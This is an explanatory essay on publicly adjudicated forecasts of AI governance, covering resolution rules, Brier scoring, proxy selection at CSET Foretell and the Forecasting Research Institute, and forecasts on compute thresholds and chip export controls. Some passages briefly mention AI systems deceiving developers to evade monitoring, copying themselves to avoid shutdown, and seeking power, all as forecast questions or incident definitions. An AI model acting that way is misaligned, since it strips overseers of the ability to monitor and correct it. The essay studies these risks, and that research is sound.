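# Publicly scored forecasts of AI governance: compute rules, incident reports and other proxies

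## What is a publicly adjudicated forecast, and why make one about AI governance?

A publicly adjudicated forecast is a published probability of a future event, with written rules that let a named party declare afterwards what happened. Anyone can then check how accurate the forecast was. Websites, research institutes and betting exchanges now run such forecasts on the governance of artificial intelligence, meaning the laws, rules and institutions that guide how people build and use it. The questions include whether a government will restrict sales of AI chips, whether a legislature will pass an AI law, and how many AI accidents a database will list by the end of the year.

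### One question, from opening to score

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) is a typical case. The Initiative was a website, run by the policy research organisation RAND, where specialists and members of the public gave probabilities on policy questions. In this case, they judged whether the United States would bring in new or wider export controls in 2025. Export controls require sellers to get a government licence to ship certain goods abroad. The question covered advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system).

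That leaves much open to dispute, so RAND's staff attached conditions. The control had to take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025 and go beyond what was already in place on 13 January. It had to apply broadly, so a ban aimed only at China would not count, but a worldwide rule with exemptions for some countries would. It also had to appear in the published regulations or in an official announcement from the Department of Commerce or its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

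Forecasters could change their numbers as often as they liked, and the site combined everyone's current numbers into one. On 9 May the combined figure was 55% for Yes. (This is calculated from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a page comparing one person's forecasts with the crowd's, which gives 10% in December and a fall of 45 points since 9 May.) Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), a press release in which the government dropped the January controls two days before companies had to comply with them and promised a replacement without giving a date. The RAND Forecasting Initiative figure had barely changed by 31 July, when it was 56%, presumably because many people expected the replacement before New Year.

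Individual forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative disagreed a good deal. One put the probability of Yes at 8% on 26 August, when the crowd forecast was 40%, and another put it at 70% on 22 September, when the crowd forecast was 36%. The last crowd forecast before the question closed was 5%, and RAND's staff resolved the question as No.

That answer took some judgement, because the press release of 13 May also announced three pieces of guidance, one of them on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, under a headline about strengthening export controls. The staff evidently thought that guidance did not count as a new control. In November they opened a successor question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025), which specifies that a rule must be legally enforceable and that non-binding guidance does not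 count.

The last step is to score the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better. In the version described in the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Good Judgment Open (GJ Open), another public forecasting site, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The crowd's closing 5% would score 0.005 for that day, its 56% at the end of July would score about 0.63, and the other forecaster's 70% would score 0.98. Both sites score forecasts day by day, so the closing figure makes the crowd look better than it was over the year.

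### The vocabulary

A forecasting question consists of its text, a closing date and resolution criteria, which are the conditions for deciding the answer. The resolver, which can be a person, a staff team, a panel or a vote, declares the answer. This step is adjudication, though most sites call it resolution. RAND's staff had sole discretion over it, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A resolver can also annul a question, closing it without an answer and leaving its forecasts unscored. *Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported* (Lawrence, 2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether controlled chips would reach China by 2024, 2026 or 2032. All three parts were annulled in March 2025.

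Small choices in the criteria matter a lot. GJ Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* asked whether the United States would restrict exports of one particular Nvidia chip to China, and counted a restriction only from the date the rule took effect. A rule published in October that took effect in late November would therefore have left the answer at No. The question did close at No, with the crowd at 10% for Yes, but such a No may not mean that the government did nothing.

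The combined figure is the crowd forecast. There is more than one way to calculate it, so the same individual forecasts could produce different crowd forecasts. RAND began with the plain mean of all current forecasts and planned to give more weight later to people with better records. GJ Open shows the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts.

One question cannot show whether a forecaster is any good. Events with a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty, so if the export question had resolved Yes, we could not have told whether the forecaster was unlucky or had poor judgement. With many questions, we can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance should happen.

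### Where the practice comes from, and who runs it now

The method grew out of a tournament started in 2011 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In the tournament, called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, teams of researchers competed to forecast world events such as the fall of a ruler or the outbreak of a conflict. The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, won. It called its most accurate participants, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters. They stayed ahead of their peers the following year, which is good evidence that some of their success was skill. But most of the questions were about geopolitics over months, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to AI or to forecasts over decades.

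Good Judgment Open descends from that project. Like Metaculus, it is an open platform where anyone can register and forecast. On Metaculus, 92 people forecast *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), which resolved Yes in July 2024. Government-linked programmes gather forecasts to inform officials and analysts. Georgetown University's Foretell became INFER at the University of Maryland and then RAND's site. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has now closed, leaving an archive of 298 scored questions. Expert panels, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), put repeated rounds of questions to chosen specialists. In prediction markets, people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. They use play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. Manifold's *US bans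 TSMC from selling advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies*, for instance, was a market on whether Washington would tighten the rules for the Taiwanese chipmaker.

### The trouble with the questions people care about

Most people who worry about AI governance are concerned with larger questions than licensing rules, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, give a few people lasting power over the rest, or spread its benefits widely. Some of these outcomes are decades away. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues worked on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a forecast that nobody could score if it came true. Other outcomes are too vague to score reliably, because two honest judges could look at the same country in 2050 and disagree about whether AI had brought it broad benefit.

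Forecasters therefore use a proxy, which is an observable event or number that people forecast because they think it influences, or gives evidence about, an outcome they cannot score directly. A resolver can check a law, an export licence or a count of incidents within months. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre that created Foretell, described three possible futures for US-China tensions and the AI industry, broke each into near-term predictors, found one or more metrics for each predictor, and asked the crowd to forecast the metrics. McCaslin and colleagues instead interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to get 75 questions whose answers ought to change a person's view of AI risk.

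Even a modest proxy takes effort to define. For the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the staff defined a law that would "substantively regulate" AI as an Act of Congress that mentions AI explicitly, creates binding requirements and goes beyond general technology law. Executive orders, research funding and bare definitions of AI did not count. The staff would judge anything in between by the "spirit" of the criteria. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no qualifying law passed before 2026.

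A narrow question is easy to settle but can miss an important event that takes a form the question doesn't cover. For example, a presidential order would have left the RAND question at No, even if its effects were large. GJ Open's staff acknowledge this tension and deliberately keep some questions loose. That seems reasonable, though it gives the resolver more power.

### Compute governance

Compute means computing power, and compute governance means rules and policies on the chips, data centres and processing that companies use to train and run AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why this approach appeals to governments. Training a leading model can take thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide. A government can keep a physical chip from a buyer far more easily than an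 algorithm or a data file. Computing power can also be measured, and a few firms dominate the key steps in making the chips. These properties help a government see who is building what, influence who can build, or stop a dangerous project. The January 2025 rule, for example, required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a figure of this kind is called a compute threshold). It also sorted countries into three tiers, from 18 close allies that faced few limits to China and Russia, whose applications officials would refuse by default. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has limits, because algorithms and hardware improve, some small specialised models may be dangerous, and buyers have an incentive to evade the rules.

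Policy in this area also regularly produces dated events that forecasters can try to predict. On 13 January 2026 the US government moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) treats as a notable loosening. Meanwhile, the House of Representatives again passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to address customers who rent chips over the internet instead of importing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the bill's success to depend partly on how lawmakers define a cloud service as an export. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Lennart Heim, a lead writer of the compute paper, points out that export controls themselves depend on predictions that AI will keep needing compute and that the hardware will improve.

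### Incident reporting

Incident reporting is the recording of harms or near-harms involving AI, so that people can warn users, find causes and write better rules. Aviation is a common model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, cites the confidential safety reports that NASA collects for the US aviation regulator. Much of the recording for AI so far happens in public databases. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, finds cases for its AI Incidents Monitor in the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases hold only what has become public or what somebody chose to submit. Governments have begun to require reports by law, with deadlines that *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The European Union's AI Act allows two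 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows fifteen days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

What counts as an incident differs between schemes. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the EU's definition mostly requires actual harm. California's definition also covers one kind of event that need not harm anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The OECD's monitor lists hazards as well as incidents, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). So "how many AI incidents will there be next year?" can't be answered until the person asking it names a database. Questions about legal dates also need to be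 specific, because deadlines can change. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Influencing the outcome, or only signalling it

Some proxies influence the long-run outcome, meaning that changing the proxy on its own would change the outcome, while others are signals that merely tend to move with it. A legal duty to report incidents may influence the outcome, because a company that must report a failure within days has a reason to look for failures, and regulators get a chance to act. A count of incidents is mostly a signal, though a forecasting site may well list it beside the duty. If someone deleted half the records in the AI Incident Database, the count would halve but AI would be no safer, and perhaps slightly less safe, since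 people learn from the records.

Many proxies are both signals and influences. A worldwide chip rule changes who can train large models, and it is also evidence that a government is willing to act. The distinction still matters because the two roles fail in different ways. A signal becomes unreliable when something other than what it is meant to track changes it. For example, an incident count can double because journalists took an interest or a new law forced companies to report incidents. The concern with an influencing proxy is whether it helps or harms. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which compute policies would be desirable, and they warn that design details could turn a helpful policy into a harmful one. A forecaster can correctly predict that a rule will pass while nobody knows whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely.

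McCaslin and colleagues partly avoid this problem. They value a question by how much people would learn about the risk of extinction from its answer, and an answer can be informative even if the event itself doesn't change that risk.

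## How are the proxies chosen?

People who run forecasting projects mostly choose their proxies by judgement. They imagine possible futures, work out what would probably happen along the way, and keep the events and numbers that somebody can check. Georgetown's CSET, which ran the Foretell project from 2020, and the Forecasting Research Institute have published enough detail for outsiders to examine that judgement.

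### From a scenario to a set of statistics

Foretell's staff wanted to know what American technology and security policy would have to deal with in 2025. That question was too distant and vague to put to a crowd directly, so Foretell used a simplified version of Philip Tetlock's proposal to forecast clusters of questions (Page, Aiken and Murdick, *Future Indices*, 2020). Each question in a cluster is narrow enough for a resolver to settle, and the answers together should make one side of a larger argument look more plausible.

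Choosing proxies begins with scenarios. In *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, Aiken and Page (2020) combined two uncertainties, the level of US-China tension and how well the AI industry does. In the scenario called Domestic & Securitized, the economy stays weak, tensions rise and defence money replaces private money in AI. In Virtually Integrated, tensions ease while the industry booms and hires remotely around the world. In Tense Economic-Security Balance, tensions and the industry both grow, so security rules repeatedly conflict with companies' wish for free trade and foreign staff. CSET left out the remaining combination, lower tensions and a shrinking AI industry, because it seemed unlikely after talks with experts.

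The staff then listed predictors for each scenario, trends they would expect to see within 3 to 18 months if that scenario were developing. For each predictor they looked for metrics, or numbers that someone already collects. For rising US-China tensions they used the value of trade between the countries, the number of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals, unfavourable public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Foretell's roughly 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields, saw the past values of each metric and forecast the future ones.

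In the launch post, Aiken and Page gave no metric for three of the eight predictors of Tense Economic-Security Balance and wrote "Seeking suggestions" instead. The three were public interest in automation, growing controversy over open research, and growing controversy over skilled migration and international supply chains. The last two concern political conflict, which is a large part of the scenario but much harder to measure than, for example, the number of visas.

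### Trend departure

A policy analyst can't judge whether a forecast of $510 billion in trade is surprising without knowing the past trend. Foretell therefore compared each forecast with a projection from past data, made with exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method. The trend departure is the gap between the forecast and the projection, divided by the width of the projection's 95% interval.

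CSET worked through US-China trade in 2020 as an example. The projection was $635 billion, the crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The projection's interval was $151 billion wide. So:

- forecast departure: (510 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.8
- actual departure: (560 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.5
- the crowd's error: the difference between them, 0.3

The crowd was right that trade would fall short of the trend, but it expected too large a shortfall. Its error was still smaller than the projection's, which was 0.5.

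However, the projection was easy to beat here. Page and colleagues put trade in 2019 at $560 billion as well, so a forecast that repeated the latest figure would have been almost exactly right and would have beaten both the crowd and the projection. CSET didn't report how such a no-change forecast would have done on its other metrics, so some of the crowd's success may be due to weak projections.

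Dividing by the interval puts steady and erratic metrics on one scale. In 2019, trade came in $109 billion below its projection. The interval was only $71 billion wide because earlier years had followed a steady trend, so the departure was 1.5. For 2021, the crowd forecast a larger gap of $142 billion, but the shock of 2019 had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9.

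The final step is aggregation. Page and colleagues averaged the departures of the four metrics for US-China tensions, which were 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, and got 0.6. They also showed how much the result depends on the weights. It is 0.8 with half the weight on trade, a tenth on airspace incursions and a fifth on each of the others. Someone who thought military incidents mattered most might give half the weight to incursions and split the rest equally, which would give 0.4.

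Their results in October 2020 looked like this, with "for" meaning that the forecast trend is one the scenario predicts:

| Predictor | Forecast departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | for | against | for |
| Defence spending on AI research | +0.2 | for | against | for |
| Commercial spending on AI research | +0.2 | against | for | for |
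| Skilled-labour migration | −0.3 | for | against | not used |
| Remote technology work | +5.2 | against | for | not used |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with high tensions were the most likely, relying mainly on the crowd's forecasts of tensions and defence spending. They did not average each scenario's column in their published figures. If we do, counting a departure as positive if it is "for" the scenario and negative if it is "against", Virtually Integrated comes first with about +0.9, Tense Economic-Security Balance gets +0.3, and Domestic & Securitized comes last with −0.9. The order changes because the pandemic had sent remote work far off its old trend, and that one number is large enough to outweigh the rest.

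They had deliberately chosen not to average at this level, because they thought it would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting the predictors. That was sensible, but it means people ranked the scenarios by reading a table, with no rule for how much a jump in remote work should count. They also argued that disputable technical choices shouldn't matter much because the method is meant to detect only big changes, but the biggest change in this table is the one that causes the problem.

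### The test on sixteen metrics

CSET later checked the 16 metrics whose questions had resolved. The crowd's mean error was 0.34, compared with about 0.55 for the projection. If differences below 0.1 count as ties, the crowd was more accurate on eight metrics, less accurate on three and tied on five.

That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. If the crowd and the projection were equally good, so that each of the 11 untied metrics was a coin toss, the crowd would still win eight or more about 11% of the time. CSET also urged caution because the sample was small and the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions stayed open after the forecast period had begun, so forecasters might have seen part of the answer. Where that risk seemed highest, CSET recalculated using earlier forecasts and found no material difference.

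Four of the crowd's biggest misses came in pairs. Forecasters expected the Pentagon's AI contracts and grants to rise well above the projection, but both came in below it. They also expected funding for facial-recognition companies, and media controversy about the technology, to stay on trend, but both fell sharply. The Pentagon miss matters more for the method, because expected growth in defence spending was one of the two main reasons for favouring the high-tension scenarios. It also shows that a cluster of metrics can contain less evidence than it seems to, because a forecaster with one wrong idea about the Pentagon will get both contracts and grants wrong.

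Even if the crowd had forecast all 16 metrics perfectly, we wouldn't know whether airspace incursions over Japan are a good guide to the future of the AI industry. CSET's staff chose the metrics because they seemed relevant, and Foretell had no way of measuring relevance.

### What an answer is worth

One way to measure it is to ask how much someone would change their mind on learning the answer. Here is an invented example. A forecaster thinks there is a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe this century. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain proxy event will happen by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 9%. Her estimate if it doesn't happen is then fixed at 4%, because the two cases have to average out to what she believes now:

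0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 4% = 5%

These are conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of one event on the assumption that another does or does not occur. On average her estimate won't move, because the possible rise and fall cancel out. If she expected it to go up, she should raise it today. So a measure of the question's value has to count the size of the changes and ignore their direction.

McCaslin and colleagues used a measure from information theory, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a change from probability p to probability q, it is:

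D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each is. In the example, D is 0.01984 for a change from 5% to 9% and 0.00163 for a change from 5% to 4%, so the value is 0.2 × 0.01984 + 0.8 × 0.00163, or about 0.0053. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give her the maximum value, which is 0.286 by the same measure. This proxy gives her about 1.8% of that.

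That value is low, even though the event would nearly double her estimate, because the event probably won't happen, and she will learn little if it doesn't. If its chance were 1% instead of 20%, and she would still go to 9%, the question would be worth only about 0.07% of the maximum. The best proxies have a reasonable chance of going either way, and their outcomes would change the forecaster's estimate substantially.

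### Asking specialists for the questions

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to judge the 75 questions from their interviews. In each interview, which took about an hour, the specialist gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They then suggested events that were at least 10% likely by some date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They picked the best one, said what their new probability would be if it happened, and repeated these steps for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of events that branches at each date and ends in the risk of extinction. Each interviewee could win $1,000 for producing one of the most valuable questions.

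Staff turned these ideas into questions that a resolver could settle. For each draft, they considered how the question could resolve Yes when the important thing hadn't happened, or No when it had. They also adjusted thresholds so that the answer wasn't obvious in advance.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers choose a shortlist. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven AI specialists who were worried about extinction rated a few questions each. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

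Nine of the 13 shortlisted interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. The table gives some of the scores, as percentages of the maximum:

| Question | Date | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge that the response hasn't reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
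| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Heavy AI investment, with alignment very difficult and little political attention to safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
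| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned (reliably doing what people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Compute restrictions (popular question) | 2050–2070 | 0.13% | not asked |

These scores are fragile. The question about people losing access to money, voting and so on scored 3.55% almost entirely because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's score for the question was 25%, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between the 2030 questions was statistically significant. The shortlisting was also a poor guide to what the specialists would value. The researchers deliberately included a question from the bottom half of the ranking, on AI systems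 buying goods by themselves, and the specialists rated it second among the 2030 questions.

The two groups also disagreed about which questions were informative. The superforecasters, who on average put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, mostly wanted evidence of concrete harm. The specialists, who put the risk at about 17%, found questions about alignment most informative. They also found the popular question on human-level AI fairly informative (4.19%), so the claim that interviews produce better questions rests on the superforecasters' ratings.

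The low score for compute restrictions could easily mislead readers about how much good the policy does. A government might restrict computing power because AI had become more dangerous, and the restriction might then reduce the danger. A forecaster who expected both would hardly change her estimate on hearing of the restriction, even if it had done a great deal of good.

Accidents pose a similar problem, because whether an AI incident should raise or lower a forecast of risk depends on the kind of incident and on what people expect governments to do about it. The specialists would have nearly doubled their estimate of extinction risk if AI systems had shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the work, asked why. A warning shot (an early, limited disaster) suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten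 governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six specialists had answered each question, and that this kind of event might not provoke a useful response. It added that the worried participants in another of its studies, many of them the same people, would have lowered their estimates after a series of increasingly serious accidents.

McCaslin and colleagues also tested a small cluster of four of the superforecasters' most informative questions, asking for the risk of extinction under each of the 16 possible combinations of answers. The average estimate, currently 0.94%, would rise to 10.7 times that level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. This supports Tetlock's idea that several answers together can be much more informative than one. But the same group's average had been only 0.25% some months earlier, and it rose because two members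 changed their minds before any of the questions had resolved.

All of these scores depend on forecasters predicting how they would react to news. As the questions resolve from 2030 onward, the researchers hope to check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. Since August 2024, the public has been able to make the same kind of forecast in a Metaculus series by McCaslin and colleagues, which pairs the extinction question with each of four indicators.

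### Questions that explain a disagreement

A proxy might also be useful for showing which side of an argument is right. The institute looked for questions that could do this in a project it called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 specialists concerned about it. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued and proposed cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

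The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason. Three of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates credited the greater political and public attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Three people is a very small sample, but their answers suggest that political reactions can be informative proxies.

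The best of the near-term questions for bringing the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, one from each side, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

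The question could shift both sides' views, for different reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration, while the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress went by without one. The two sides' best questions otherwise had little in common. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Popular subjects such as the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes.

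Most of the disagreement was about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. It is hard to think of an event before 2030 that would settle this disagreement.

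Both groups did find another question very informative: whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This may be reasonable, since people you trust might have learned something you haven't. The weakness of this proxy is that people who are all watching each other could change their views a lot without any new evidence about AI.

A low score can also mean that the researchers asked about the wrong events. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests starting from another person's model of how events lead to the outcome and putting your own probabilities into it. That way, you can at least notice an event you had left out.

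### Easy to settle, or worth knowing

Other people have published lists of questions for forecasters to pick from. *AI safety forecasting questions*, which Nuño Sempere posted on his website in 2023, is a long list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. It rates each question's importance from one to three stars and labels the top ones by what to do with them. Some are ready for a forecasting tournament, others need a rough calculation, a research project or better data, and some can't be answered with reasonable effort.

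Importance and ease of adjudication often conflict on the list. The amount of computation in the largest AI training run has three stars and suits a tournament. The chance that the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computation will send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet also has three stars, but nobody can settle that question. The same is true of the amount that China's government will spend on training AI up to 2040, since Beijing probably won't publish it. The number of factories that the chipmaker TSMC will own outside Taiwan by 2030 has one star, though anyone could settle it.

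The list's remedy is a resolution council, a panel that would give its best estimate when there is no official source. This lets forecasters work on more important questions, but they have to predict what the panel will think as well as what will happen. McCaslin and colleagues did something similar with an idea from one of their interviews, that developers would build an AI able to plan and understand its strategic position. Their question asks whether the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had defined this kind of system, will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident one exists. That is easy to check, and it probably keeps more of the original idea than a test score would. Another of their questions, on whether alignment research had made little difference, requires among other things that none of six named organisations win a top paper prize at three AI conferences, so the answer could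 depend on a prize committee's taste in papers.

Questions about governance have the same difficulty. It would be very useful to forecast whether AI companies will keep their safety promises, because so much policy relies on them. But a resolver can hardly tell whether a company has broken a promise to make theft of its models "unlikely" if the company never defined that word. A precise question can also fail if an irrelevant event can settle it. For example, if a question asks whether the US government will nationalise a company that does AI research, nationalising a failing carmaker with a self-driving division to rescue it would make the answer Yes.

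Ease of adjudication may also influence which subjects attract questions. McCaslin and colleagues sorted their interview set and the platforms' questions by subject. Of the platforms' questions, 48% were about the speed of AI progress and 7% about harm from AI, compared with 36% and 20% of the interview set. Benchmark scores and release dates are public, so someone writing a question quickly will naturally use them. But the interview set also had a smaller share of social, political and economic questions (24% against 33%), so someone interested mainly in laws and institutions would not necessarily find it more useful.

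The interviews were also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could take over some of the work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) shows the kind of instructions a model might need. When breaking a question into smaller ones, the model should define every term, avoid overlapping questions, and choose ones whose answers are far from certain. That last rule is useful but doesn't guarantee relevance, since a coin toss is as uncertain as a question can be but has no bearing on AI.

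Finally, whoever chooses the proxies has to decide which outcome they should help predict. The institute measured its questions against extinction and existential catastrophe. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, started from four possible states of the world in 2030 and looked for the policies that would do most to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. A question about whether three companies will own most of the world's AI chips might score close to zero on the extinction measure, but it could be one of the most informative questions for someone who worries that AI will give a few people lasting power over everyone else.

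## What has been forecast about compute governance?

Most forecasting questions about compute governance are about government decisions, such as whether the United States will limit how much computing power a company can own, make developers report large training runs, or stop chips from going to China. Others are about physical quantities, such as the size of the largest training run or the number of chips a country makes. These quantities matter because laws refer to them and because they show how much a law restricts anyone in practice.

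### Thresholds, limits and reporting duties

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI with a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on an ongoing basis. The Manifold market *Will the AI compute/training reporting requirements in §4.2* was about whether anyone would challenge this requirement in court. It had three traders and resolved No.

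Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find, before 2026, that somebody had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. The crowd forecast, from 32 people, was 90%. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had set the 10²⁶ reporting threshold, on 20 January 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question effective the same day.

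The kind of training run described in the question happened anyway. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. The estimate is from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI. The 90% therefore looks like a good forecast of the technology, but it received no score because the question also required a government finding.

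In *If Trump is elected president in 2024* (2025), Metaculus asked whether reporting requirements for foundation models (large general-purpose models) would still be in place at the end of 2025. On 1 November 2025, the forecast was 15% from a crowd that could include bots, and 5% on the main version of the question, which had fewer forecasters.

Forecasters hadn't expected the reporting duty. At a workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute in spring 2023, the median forecast was 15% that the United States would require reporting of large training runs by 2026, according to Metaculus. Biden's order came about six months later. One surprise at 15% is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, and on average only five or six people answered each question. It also isn't clear that the forecast was wrong, because the duty existed before 2026 but had ended by the time the year began.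 Participants also gave a 7% chance that firmware updates to track how chips are used would be compulsory by 2028, and a 16% chance of a US-China treaty by 2030 on mutual transparency over large training runs.

Limits on computing power itself looked unlikely in the short term. Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* (2023) asked whether the government would, before 2026, limit how much individuals or companies could have. The crowd forecast fell as low as 0.1%, and Manifold's copy of the question, which had the same title, traded at 1.5% in December 2025. The answer was No. Forecasters were much less sure when the deadline was 2050. Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022) stood at 41.9% in December 2024, with the middle half of forecasts between 22% and 60%, and at 39.9% in 2026.

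In November 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. An executive order in June 2026 set up only voluntary testing of advanced models before release, with a 30-day window. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes language in the order that prevents officials from using it to create a compulsory licence.

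### Exports of chips, computing time and models

RAND's 2025 question about new export controls could only resolve Yes if the government added controls. Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* was about whether the administration would keep the core of the existing rule through July 2025. The market resolved No in August, and was easy to settle because of the same May announcement that had complicated RAND's question.

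When the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its successor question in November 2025, officials had said they wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule but hadn't finished formally rescinding it. Either yes or no could therefore be defended as the answer to whether the United States "had" such a rule in the second half of 2025.

Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* had a deadline at the end of 2025. The crowd forecast was 75% in January 2025, the month in which the diffusion rule introduced controls on model weights. Manifold's copy of the question was still at 80% in July, two months after the government had dropped the rule. Presumably many traders thought the January rule had already been enough for a Yes. If so, the price mainly reflected how they expected the resolver to interpret the word "enact". The question was also confusingly drafted, because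 its description of US law in May 2023 has "does have" such controls where the rest of the paragraph only makes sense with "does not".

In January 2025, forecasts on Metaculus' *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?* gave an 89% chance that the US would deny trained models to some entities, an 85% chance that it would deny them to some countries but fewer than 100, and a 10% chance that it would deny them to 100 or more countries.

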